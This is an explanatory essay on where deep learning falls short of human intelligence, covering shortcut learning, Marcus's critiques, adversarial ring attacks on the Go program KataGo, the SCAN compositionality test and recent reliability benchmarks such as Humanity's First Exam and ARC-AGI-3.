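# The Limits of Deep Learning Compared with Human Intelligence: Narrow Skills, Abstraction, Causal Reasoning and Continual Learning

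## What critics say deep learning lacks

Deep learning is a way of making software by training a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected arithmetic units. Engineers adjust the network on many examples until it gives the right answers, instead of writing out the rules as programmers traditionally did. The idea is decades old, but it became the leading technique in artificial intelligence only after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network in ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into a thousand categories, and almost halved the best previous error rate. Advances in speech recognition, translation and board games followed, and then came the large language models behind today's chatbots.

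Neural networks have had critics for nearly as long as they have existed, but the current critique dates from three works of the late 2010s. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016; final journal version 2017) compared the networks of the day with what psychologists know about human learning. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had been testing neural networks since the 1990s, listed ten concerns in *Deep Learning* (2018). In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the Google engineer François Chollet objected to how the field measured progress.

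Most criticism of deep learning falls under four complaints. The first is that networks learn narrow skills that do not transfer. The second is that they are weak at combining what they have learned and at abstraction, which means drawing a general rule or concept from examples so that it applies to new ones. The third is that they learn correlations rather than causes, and the fourth is that they do not keep learning after training. Whether these faults are temporary or inherent in the method depends a good deal on how training works.

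### How a network is trained

Every connection between two units carries a number, its weight, which multiplies the signal that passes along it. The weights hold what the network has learned, and at the start they are random. Training goes round a short loop. The network receives an input, say an image of a handwritten 7, and computes an output. A formula called the loss measures how far that output lies from the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out the gradient: for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. Finally every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

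w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent.

A network with a single weight w outputs w·x for any input x. Suppose w starts at 1 and the training example is x = 2, with the right answer 6. The network outputs 2, so the squared-error loss is L = (2 − 6)² = 16 and the gradient is 2·(2 − 6)·2 = −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step moves the weight from 1 to 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and cuts the loss to 5.76. Further steps bring w close to 3. Real networks learn the same way on a larger scale. The 2012 ImageNet network had 60 million weights and learned from roughly a million labelled photographs.

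A large language model is a network trained to predict the next word in a text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next word. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from rewards without being shown the answer.

After training, developers freeze the weights. They normally keep training separate from inference, the phase in which the finished network does its work. One reason is that a training step takes more computation, since it has to run backward through the network as well as forward. Another is quality control, because a company can test one fixed set of weights and then run identical copies for millions of users. The most troublesome reason is that training on something new tends to damage what the network could do before, a sharp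 loss that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. So developers collect fresh data, train away from the users and release a new version.

A network with frozen weights can still adapt in a weaker sense. In *Deep Learning for AI*, their 2021 Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton observed that most networks change at only two speeds. The weights change slowly over many examples, and the activity of the units changes with each new input. In a language model, the fast changes depend on the context window, which is the text and other input the model can take into account at one time. A model given three solved examples of an unfamiliar task in its context window will often solve a fourth. This is called in-context learning, and because the weights have not changed, its effect ends when the examples leave the window. Agents, which are models that take actions in an environment over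 many steps, partly get around this with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, notes and memory.

### Why a good score may not carry over

Engineers normally test a network on examples held back from training. A good score predicts good performance on new cases if they come from the same distribution, meaning that the same process produces them in the same proportions. Bengio and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic because people and other agents keep changing the world, and they note that even the best systems tend to do worse in the field than in the laboratory. The held-out score does not guarantee performance on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data.

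In 1997, Marcus trained small networks to copy a number, so that an input of 12 should produce an output of 12. The numbers were in binary, with one unit for each digit, and every number in the training set was even. The networks learned to copy these numbers and could also copy some even numbers that were not in the training set. They failed every time on odd numbers, answering 14, for instance, when the input was 15.

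Marcus trained neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. Two rules fitted these examples equally well: copy every digit, or copy every digit except the last and then write 0. Given 15 (1111), the first rule produces 1111 and the second produces 1110, which is 14. A person would choose plain copying. Gradient descent did not favour it, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the signal entering it. The last input digit was always 0, so the weights leading out of it never moved from their random starting values. Marcus found that adding units or layers made no difference. He concluded that such networks interpolate well among cases near their training examples but extrapolate badly beyond them.

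Much larger systems later showed something similar. Marcus cites a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen networks that answered questions about short passages. When they added a distracting sentence to the passages, such as an invented one about a quarterback in a different championship, mean accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

### The four gaps

Someone who learned to drive in France can hire a car in Britain and keep to the left straight away. Critics said that neural networks could not adapt their skills in this way. Lake and colleagues illustrated the problem with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping across moving ice floes. A person who has learned the game can immediately play for the lowest possible score, finish each level at the last moment, or beat a friend by only a little. The network that DeepMind had trained on the game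 would have needed retraining for each of these goals, and its performance would have collapsed if the objects had merely changed colour.

Chollet explains why people mistake a machine's skill for general intelligence. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can safely expect that person to learn other things too. We cannot infer the same from a chess program's skill, because its developers can raise that skill as far as they like with training data or built-in knowledge, and the intelligence on display is then largely their own. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), raises the concern that his definition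 is too narrow and that the puzzles may measure an aptitude for puzzles of that kind.

In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a definition in words. His example was "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 and under the age of 21. People who read this definition know at once whether they have a schmister, and can guess that their parents no longer do. Today's language models can learn such a definition from the context window and apply it. Marcus also argued that deep learning struggles with compositional generalization, the handling of new combinations of parts that were learned separately. An English speaker who hears that John pilked a football to Mary knows that one can also say that John pilked Mary the football, and that Eliza might pilk the ball to Alec. Bengio and colleagues conceded that the networks of 2021 fell short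 of people in this respect, since people can correctly interpret combinations of familiar concepts that their past experience would have made extremely unlikely.

Critics say that deep learning finds correlations without representing their causes. Taller children, for example, know more words, and any parent understands that growing up produces both and that neither causes the other. A network trained on heights and vocabularies learns that the two go together but, as Marcus puts it, has no inherent representation of why. Lake and colleagues make this criticism central to their case, contrasting pattern recognition, which predicts a label or a reward, with model-building, in which the learner works out how a situation works and can then explain it, imagine how it might have gone differently, and plan. In current vocabulary, people have world models, which are internal representations of how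 an environment works that can be used for prediction and planning.

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills over time without losing old ones or the ability to learn more. A new employee who learns the filing system in her first week still knows it in the second, and keeps the skills she already had. A network with frozen weights retains nothing from its use once the context window is cleared. If its developers keep training it, they run into catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning erases old skills. After long training on a changing stream of tasks, they also run into loss of plasticity, a decline in the network's ability to learn new ones. Marcus made a related criticism, that deep learning presumes a largely stable world. His example was Google Flu Trends, a statistical model, though not a deep network, that estimated flu cases from web searches. It did well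 for a while, then missed the peak of the 2013 season.

### Three claims that sound alike

"Deep learning cannot do this" may mean that the systems of the time fail a test, that the method could never pass it, or that the method does pass but needs far more data or computing power than a person. People, including the original critics, often confuse these claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

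The Atari game Frostbite shows how much more practice a network can need than a person. DeepMind's network trained for the equivalent of 924 hours of play and reached less than 10% of the score of a professional gamer who had practiced for about two hours. Lake and colleagues record that by 2016 improved versions had reached 83% and then 96% of the gamer's score, but the criticism that the networks learn inefficiently held up much better. One improved version reached 46% after 231 hours and was below 3.5% after two hours, when random button-pressing yields about 1.5%. Two members of Lake's group tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Within 20 minutes of starting, their best sessions scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, compared with the professional's average of 4,335.

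A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to a new game with years of experience, while the network started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, but said this was their point: people never start from scratch, and a theory of intelligence has to explain what they bring with them. That seems right, but it makes the numbers a weaker measure of learning ability, since much of the gap comes from prior knowledge. The same problem now arises in reverse, because a language model that learns a task from three examples in its context window looks very efficient unless one also counts the enormous quantity of text it was trained on.

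A claim that a network cannot do something needs an argument about its mechanism, because repeated failures are not enough to prove it and could be followed by a success that refutes it. Marcus's even-number experiment includes such an argument, but it covers only networks of one design, with numbers encoded in one way and training examples in which the last digit never varies. Adding a few odd numbers to the examples would cause the network to adjust the weights it had left untrained. Marcus grants that convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image, solves one group of these problems by letting a network recognise an object wherever it appears. He also grants that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. Much of his 2018 critique is therefore a claim about efficiency when data are limited.

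A model can score badly on a test because of how it is run. In July 2026 OpenAI reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on the latest of Chollet's tests, a set of small puzzle games. The company then changed two settings in the harness, the software that runs the model, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and could condense it when space ran short. The score tripled with no change to the model's weights. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol now finished all six.

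### The argument from scale

The best-known statement of the opposing view is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over seventy years of research, general methods that exploit ever cheaper computing, above all search and learning, had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He wrote that building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but in the long run it plateaus and even holds back progress. On this view, critics who want to build notions of objects, agents and causes into networks would be repeating an old mistake.

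In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the trend and found that a language model's loss fell as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of text and the computing power used, so that each tenfold increase cut the loss by about the same proportion. Companies could now estimate how well a larger model would predict text before paying to train it. The curve did not show which abilities would come with better prediction, and critics pressed this point. Still, scale does offer an answer to the even-number problem, because few inputs are out-of-distribution if the training data cover enough of the world.

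The central question is how much novelty would remain after training bigger networks on richer data. Lake and colleagues sympathised with the hope that this would suffice, but doubted that it was realistic. They reasoned that evolution did build a brain with the abilities they list, but did so by altering the brain's structure over millions of years, whereas gradient descent only adjusts weights within an architecture that researchers have fixed in advance. They suspected, without offering proof, that adjusting weights might not be able to produce some of these abilities, however much data one had.

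Bengio and colleagues, leading developers of deep learning, took a middle position. They noted that GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, wrote noticeably better text than GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, but argued that current deep learning had "fundamental deficiencies" which scaling alone could not overcome: it needed too many labelled examples or trials, coped worse than people when conditions changed, and had only begun to handle tasks that require a deliberate sequence of steps. Marcus made similar criticisms but proposed a different solution. Bengio and colleagues wanted neural networks that could themselves handle abstract variables, recombine pieces of knowledge and discover causes, while still learning by gradient descent. Marcus wanted hybrids that join networks to symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit symbols and rules. His example of a symbolic rule was f = ma, which gives the right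 force for any mass and acceleration, including values nobody has tried.

### Marcus's case in 2026

In a late 2024 interview with Leah Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, Marcus said that large language models had reached diminishing returns, and that generative AI could handle pattern recognition but not formal reasoning. The second claim now looks weak. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude.

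Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing, but he stressed that Alpöge had steered the work for months, and he saw the need for such a guide as a sign that AGI had not arrived. He had been warier in October about a batch of mathematical results from an unreleased OpenAI model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI, or might only be a clever use of Lean, a program that checks proofs, with no generality outside mathematics. The distinction matters because an automatic checker can supply reinforcement learning with as many reliable rewards as it can use, and few everyday tasks have one.

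Marcus also credits classical symbolic methods, rather than scaling, for the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* cites the agent's leaked source code, in which he found a central file of 3,167 lines, mostly nested IF-THEN rules with 486 branch points. The file does show that engineers at a leading company wanted hand-written rules around their network. Determining whether the rules or the network contributed more would require testing different networks with the same hand-written code, and Marcus offers no such comparison.

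Marcus had a better case in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported the score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and found that the model had kept compact symbolic notes on how each game worked. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build symbolic world models, an approach he had urged on the field for years despite much hostility. He has a point about the value of explicit symbols, but the trained network wrote these symbols itself, which is closer to what Bengio and colleagues hoped for than to a hybrid that engineers assemble by hand.

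His remaining criticism concerns reliability. The key question for him is how robust Astra's new ability is, and he suspects that the model will have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), written in mid-November, he complained that AI systems remain poor at following instructions. These criticisms are about how current systems behave, and their weight depends on measurements of how performance changes when the conditions of a task change.

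## Expert game players and general models that stumble on small changes

The Atari game Breakout is a simple test of what happens to a trained network when its task changes slightly. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up at rows of bricks, which vanish when hit. By 2015, a DeepMind network was scoring more than ten times as high as a professional games tester.

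Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) at Vicarious AI tested whether such skill would carry over to a rearranged screen. In *Schema Networks*, they trained networks on the standard layout with A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method at the time. They stopped training after 200,000 frames and had the networks play four altered versions, in which the ball bounced and points were scored as before. One A3C network saw only the picture. Another also received labels showing which pixels belonged to the ball, walls, bricks and parts of the paddle. The table gives average scores per game.

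| Change to the game | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| One block of bricks that reappears at random | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| No bricks, three balls to keep in the air | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

A person who can play Breakout would hardly notice the higher paddle. It is unclear how far A3C's scores fell, because Kansky and colleagues did not test A3C on the standard layout. The closest comparison is their own system, the Schema Network, which averaged 36.33 on standard Breakout and scored about the same when they moved the paddle or added the wall.

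The comparison favoured A3C in one way, since its scores are averages of the best two of five training runs. But A3C was trained on only 200,000 frames, about a thousandth of what DeepMind's network needed for Frostbite, so it was not an expert player. The researchers also built the system that beat it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what kind of thing A3C learns than of how the strongest Atari networks would have coped.

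A3C learns which button to press for each picture. A Schema Network learns rules about objects, such as that a ball next to a brick will destroy it and earn a point. Each rule has the form "if all these conditions hold now, this will be true a moment later", and several rules may predict the same event. The system chooses its actions by working backward from a reward to the button presses that would lead to it. Its rules still hold when someone raises the paddle, but the links A3C has learned between pictures and buttons do not. However, a Schema Network needs separate vision software to pick out the objects, and the researchers tested it only in game worlds where nothing happens by chance.

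### Why networks take shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, described the same kind of failure in several fields of deep learning and called it shortcut learning. A network can learn any cue that predicts the right answer in training, even one that has little to do with the task. If most training photographs of cows show them on grass, for example, it can learn to identify cows by the grass.

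Simple arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose a network should output 1 for a photograph of a cow and 0 otherwise. It receives two signals: the shape of the animal, with strength 1, and grass, with strength 3 because grass fills more of the picture. Each signal has its own weight:

output = w₁·1 + w₂·3

In the training photographs, every cow stands on grass, and the other pictures contain neither cows nor grass. Both weights start at 0. The grass signal is three times as strong as the shape signal, so each training step moves the grass weight three times as far. The output for a cow reaches 1 when the shape weight w₁ is 0.1 and the grass weight w₂ is 0.3, and the network then gets every training picture right. But it outputs only 0.1 for a cow on a beach and 0.9 for an empty meadow.

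More photographs of the same kind would not change the weights, because the loss and its gradient are already zero. A few pictures of empty meadows would fix the problem by pushing the grass weight down until only the shape counted. Fixing a shortcut therefore requires data in which the cue appears without the right answer, or the answer without the cue, but somebody first has to know which cue the model is relying on.

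Neural networks can rely on very small cues. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) changed a single pixel in each training image, using the same position and colour for every image in a category. Networks trained on these images did little better on normal ones than untrained networks. According to the paper's summary of earlier work, networks tend to learn easier features, such as background or texture, whenever these are enough to classify the training images correctly.

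In Breakout, the paddle stayed at one height throughout training, so a habit tied to that row of pixels worked as well as one tied to the paddle. Marcus's even-number networks had taken a similar shortcut. Calling such a habit a shortcut is a human judgement, since a cue like grass does predict cows in the training pictures. Only pictures where the cue fails can therefore reveal that a network relies on it.

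### KataGo and the ring of stones

The board game Go is a good test of whether brittleness comes only from too little training, because Go programs have trained on enormous numbers of games and are far stronger than any person. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, its network guides a search through possible continuations, with the amount of search measured in "visits". KataGo is superhuman with about 64 visits per move.

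Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary network solely to beat KataGo. It started from random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones that searched more. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

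Their first adversary exploited a flaw in how KataGo ended games. KataGo would pass too early, the adversary would pass too, and the game would end with the adversary ahead under the rules for computer Go. It beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when the program did no search. The researchers then added a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and the same adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

So they trained another adversary against the patched program, and this one found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole group. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

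This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo only somewhat. At a million visits the adversary won 82% of 50 games, and at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it won 72%. Yet the adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs.

A Go expert on the research team studied records of these games, learned the trick and used it without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games on a public server against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would make a professional practically certain to beat any opponent. Other people have since used the method against several more Go programs.

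The adversary searched for KataGo's worst case, and in a game with about 10¹⁷² possible positions every player arguably has a weakness somewhere. Wang and colleagues accept that weak spots were bound to exist. This one matters because it is easy to explain to a beginner. A person who lost a ring of stones this way would look out for rings in the next game, but KataGo's weights do not change between games, so the trick keeps working.

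### Retraining KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to fix the problem in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

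*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly, starting with Wu's own method, which by then had run for much longer and covered more positions. Further training raised the old adversary's win rate against this KataGo from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing power that the defence had used. A new ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits. The paper also describes an unrelated exploit, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This exploit won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search.

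Next, over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits, again by capturing rings of stones.

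The remaining possible explanation was the network's design. KataGo is a convolutional network, and its small filters might easily miss a shape as large as a ring. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can directly relate any two points on the board. They trained it to professional strength, but ring attacks beat it too.

They now think that self-play is the most likely cause. A program that practises against a copy of itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side exploits the mistake and training never corrects it. If they are right, KataGo has learned a shortcut in Geirhos's sense, a way of judging whether a group is safe that works in nearly every game it plays against itself but fails on rings. The hypothesis fits the evidence, but nobody has confirmed it by training a Go program another way and finding that it lacks the weakness.

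We learn more from the failed defences than from the original attack. Retraining gave KataGo exactly the examples it had lacked, so it should have fixed the problem easily, as with the empty meadows. It did protect the program against each particular attack, and new attacks took more resources to develop. But KataGo handled each new kind of ring almost as a separate problem, although the rings look much alike to a person and are no harder to defend against. It seems to have learned many examples of rings without the general concept, which is the failure of abstraction that the critics had described.

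### A general model finishes Pokémon

KataGo cannot play chess, and A3C had to be trained separately for each Atari game. Today's leading systems are more general. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a large language model that also accepts images, and showed it playing the 2004 video game Pokémon FireRed from start to finish. The model received only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. Anthropic had not built a program for the game. Earlier Claude models had needed a complicated harness to play Pokémon at all.

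That answers one version of the complaint about narrow skills, because the model that finished the game also writes software and answers questions about biology with the same weights. Variety in the training data probably explains much of the difference. A network trained on only one Breakout layout can come to rely on the paddle's height, whereas few accidental cues hold across text and pictures from millions of sources.

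The Pokémon run is weaker evidence of human-like learning. FireRed is one of the most thoroughly documented games in the world, and any model trained on the web has likely read walkthroughs of it. The game also lets players think for as long as necessary and try again after losing a battle. Success in a game nobody has written about is better evidence of such learning, so the score that ARC Prize reported for GPT-6 Astra on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is more informative. Finishing a game in its original form also does not show what would happen if someone altered it, which was the question in Breakout.

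### Easy questions, asked again and again

Google researchers have since looked for small changes that still cause general models to fail. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, published on 24 November, collected 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The name refers to Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge.

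The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question, the seed, and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the same logic. Kelly and colleagues score the models in several ways, and the differences between the scores are what interest them:

- pass@1 is the share of questions a model gets right on a single try.
- pass@4 counts a success if at least one of four tries is right.
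- pass⁴ counts a success only if all four tries are right.
- Family pass⁴ requires all four tries to be right on all four questions in a family, which means 16 correct answers out of 16.

The five best of the 18 models tested scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on family pass⁴. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on family pass⁴. Claude Fable 5.2, a successor to the model that finished Pokémon, scored 73.7% on family pass⁴, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

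Some of the drop from about 97% to 86% reflects a harder test rather than unreliability. If Astra's mistakes fell at random, with a 97.8% chance of success on each question, it would answer all 16 questions correctly in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4%, so most of its mistakes must come from a small number of families. This pattern is more like KataGo's trouble with rings than a person's occasional slip of attention, although on a far smaller scale.

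Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers, across all the models, to errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, breaks these errors down further, attributing 31% of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in the picture and 23% to miscounting objects.

The 73% partly reflects the mix of questions, since 316 of the 544 include an image and only 228 are pure text. If errors had been spread evenly, 58% would have been on image questions. Allowing for that, the models still went wrong on image questions at least about twice as often as on text. More thinking time also helped much less with images, probably because the model misreads the picture at the outset, and reasoning carefully from a wrong count doesn't fix it. The weakness should matter most for machines that act on what they see,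 such as robots and driverless cars.

People also make mistakes on these questions. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored higher, at 96% to 98%, though they faced the variations as well as the seeds. Because the human average covers only one attempt, we can't tell from it whether people would be more consistent over 16 attempts, though some would surely miscount at least once.

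### A test built from failures

The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions affects what the scores mean. They collected AI models' mistakes that had spread widely on social media and used them to work out a list of basic abilities to test separately. Then they wrote new questions, or seeds, and kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They did this screening in May and June 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, its smaller relative Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. A seed also had to be simple to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge, and shocking when a leading model failed it.

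This method is reasonable for finding weak spots, but its scores can't be used to estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues discarded the easy questions that all five models answered correctly every time, and there may have been a great many. People would also look brittle on a test made of questions that are trivial for computers if it kept only those that some person got wrong.

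The filter could also let in questions that models rarely got wrong. Five models tried each question four times, and one error in those 20 attempts was enough for it to pass. A question that every model answers correctly 97% of the time would therefore have a 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, chance of passing. Some seeds probably passed by chance, which would help to explain why the best models of November scored so highly on questions chosen for their difficulty. The bunching of errors suggests that other seeds did expose lasting weaknesses.

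None of this shows that the models are reliable. A user who needs to know how many mugs are in a picture needs the right answer, however rare the question, and the models that sometimes got it wrong are among the most capable ever built. But these failures are much smaller than those in Breakout, where moving the paddle by a few pixels reduced A3C's score to a small fraction of its rival's. On Humanity's First Exam, changing the wording or layout turns a few percent of the best models' answers from right to wrong, on questions that researchers had picked because models got them wrong.

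Tests of this sort also become outdated quickly. SimpleBench contains more than 200 multiple-choice text questions about everyday situations, many of them trick questions, chosen because ordinary people outscored the best models on them. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The test's owners used to state on its website that this was better than every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have now crossed the sentence out. Google plans to keep its own exam difficult by running a public competition, open until 15 December, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Renewing the exam that way would keep it useful for finding faults, but scores on different versions could not be compared, because each new set would be built from questions the latest models had failed.

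## The SCAN test: combining known words in new ways

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used this fact to argue that neural networks are the wrong model of the mind. They called the property systematicity, meaning that anyone who can understand some sentences can also understand others built from the same parts. A tourist using a phrase book, by contrast, can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning to say that it is raining.

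Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by supposing that thoughts have parts. A mind with separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a rule for combining them, can think both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" if it can think either. A network learns by adjusting its connections to fit experience, so it might acquire one thought without the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin granted in 1990 that engineers can train a network to be systematic. But they argued that engineers can just as well train one to recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John", so any systematic network is systematic only by accident. *Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma: a network that cannot explain systematicity is an inadequate theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a system of symbols is not an alternative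 to symbols.

Connectionists, as the defenders of networks were then known, had a good reply. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, pointed out that the 1988 argument would also rule out networks built to imitate an ordinary computer, which everyone agrees are possible, and the brain, which is itself a network of sorts. He traced the mistake to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, a network in which every concept has one unit of its own. Switching on the units for "John", "loves" and "the girl" produces the same pattern whoever does the loving. If many units together represent each concept, the pattern for John can change with his role in the sentence, so "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" can produce different patterns. Chalmers admitted that this makes systematic thought possible for a network but does not ensure it.

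Symbols do not ensure systematicity either, as the philosopher Ken Aizawa showed. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his example of a symbol-processing machine whose program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane" but never the reverse of any of them. The machine lacks systematicity even though the parts of its sentences have fixed meanings.

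Robert Hadley moved the dispute toward experiment in 1994, when he ranked tests for networks by difficulty. The easiest requires a network to handle a new sequence of familiar words. A harder one requires it to handle "Mary loves John" when "Mary" was never the subject of a sentence in its training.

### How SCAN works

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a test of this kind for the networks that then led the field in machine translation. SCAN is a miniature language of 13 words. A network has to translate each command into a sequence made up of six possible actions, such as JUMP and LTURN (turn left). The command "jump around left twice" builds up as follows:

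- "jump left" means LTURN JUMP.
- "jump around left" means doing that four times, to come full circle: LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.
- "jump around left twice" means doing all of that twice, which makes 16 actions.

The other words work in the same way. "Opposite" turns the agent 180 degrees before it acts, "thrice" makes it perform an action three times, and "after" makes it carry out the second of two commands first. The grammar allows 20,910 commands.

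The networks were recurrent, meaning they read a command one word at a time and keep a running summary of it in the activity of their units. A second recurrent network then turns the summary into actions. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations and divided the commands between training and testing in several ways. The table gives the best configuration's accuracy for each division, averaged over five runs, so the results are favourable to the networks.

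| Division | Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | All that need up to 22 actions | All that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| New phrase, "turn left" | "Turn left" by itself, and everything without it | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| New verb, "jump" | "Jump" by itself, and everything without it | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

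The networks did very well when the commands were divided at random into training and test sets. One trained on only 4% of the commands, about 840, got about 93% of the others right. But a command picked at random is usually similar to one in the training set. For example, "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" may be new as a whole, but each half of it occurs 83 times in the training commands.

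On the length test, the networks' few successes were almost all on the commands that needed the fewest actions. These commands all had eight or nine words, like the training commands that needed the most actions. The networks failed partly because they stopped too soon. When Lake and Baroni gave the networks the number of actions to produce, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

The new-verb test is the closest to the 1988 argument. The networks had seen "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice", and had seen "jump" by itself thousands of times, but they almost never got "jump twice" right. "Turn left" was much easier because the action LTURN appeared throughout the training set, in the answers to commands like "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only as the answer to the one-word command "jump". A network could therefore get every training example right by treating "jump"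 as a complete command with a fixed answer, without ever treating it as a verb. This is the same sort of shortcut Marcus's networks took with even numbers.

The network's internal activity fits this explanation. Lake and Baroni compared its running summaries of different commands, on a scale where 1 means that two summaries point in the same direction. "Run" and "look" scored 0.73, while "jump" was closest to "run", at 0.15.

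Even the network that passed the "turn left" test had not learned the rule a person would learn. It correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its mistakes were on commands that joined two shorter ones, one of which was "turn left" or "turn left thrice".

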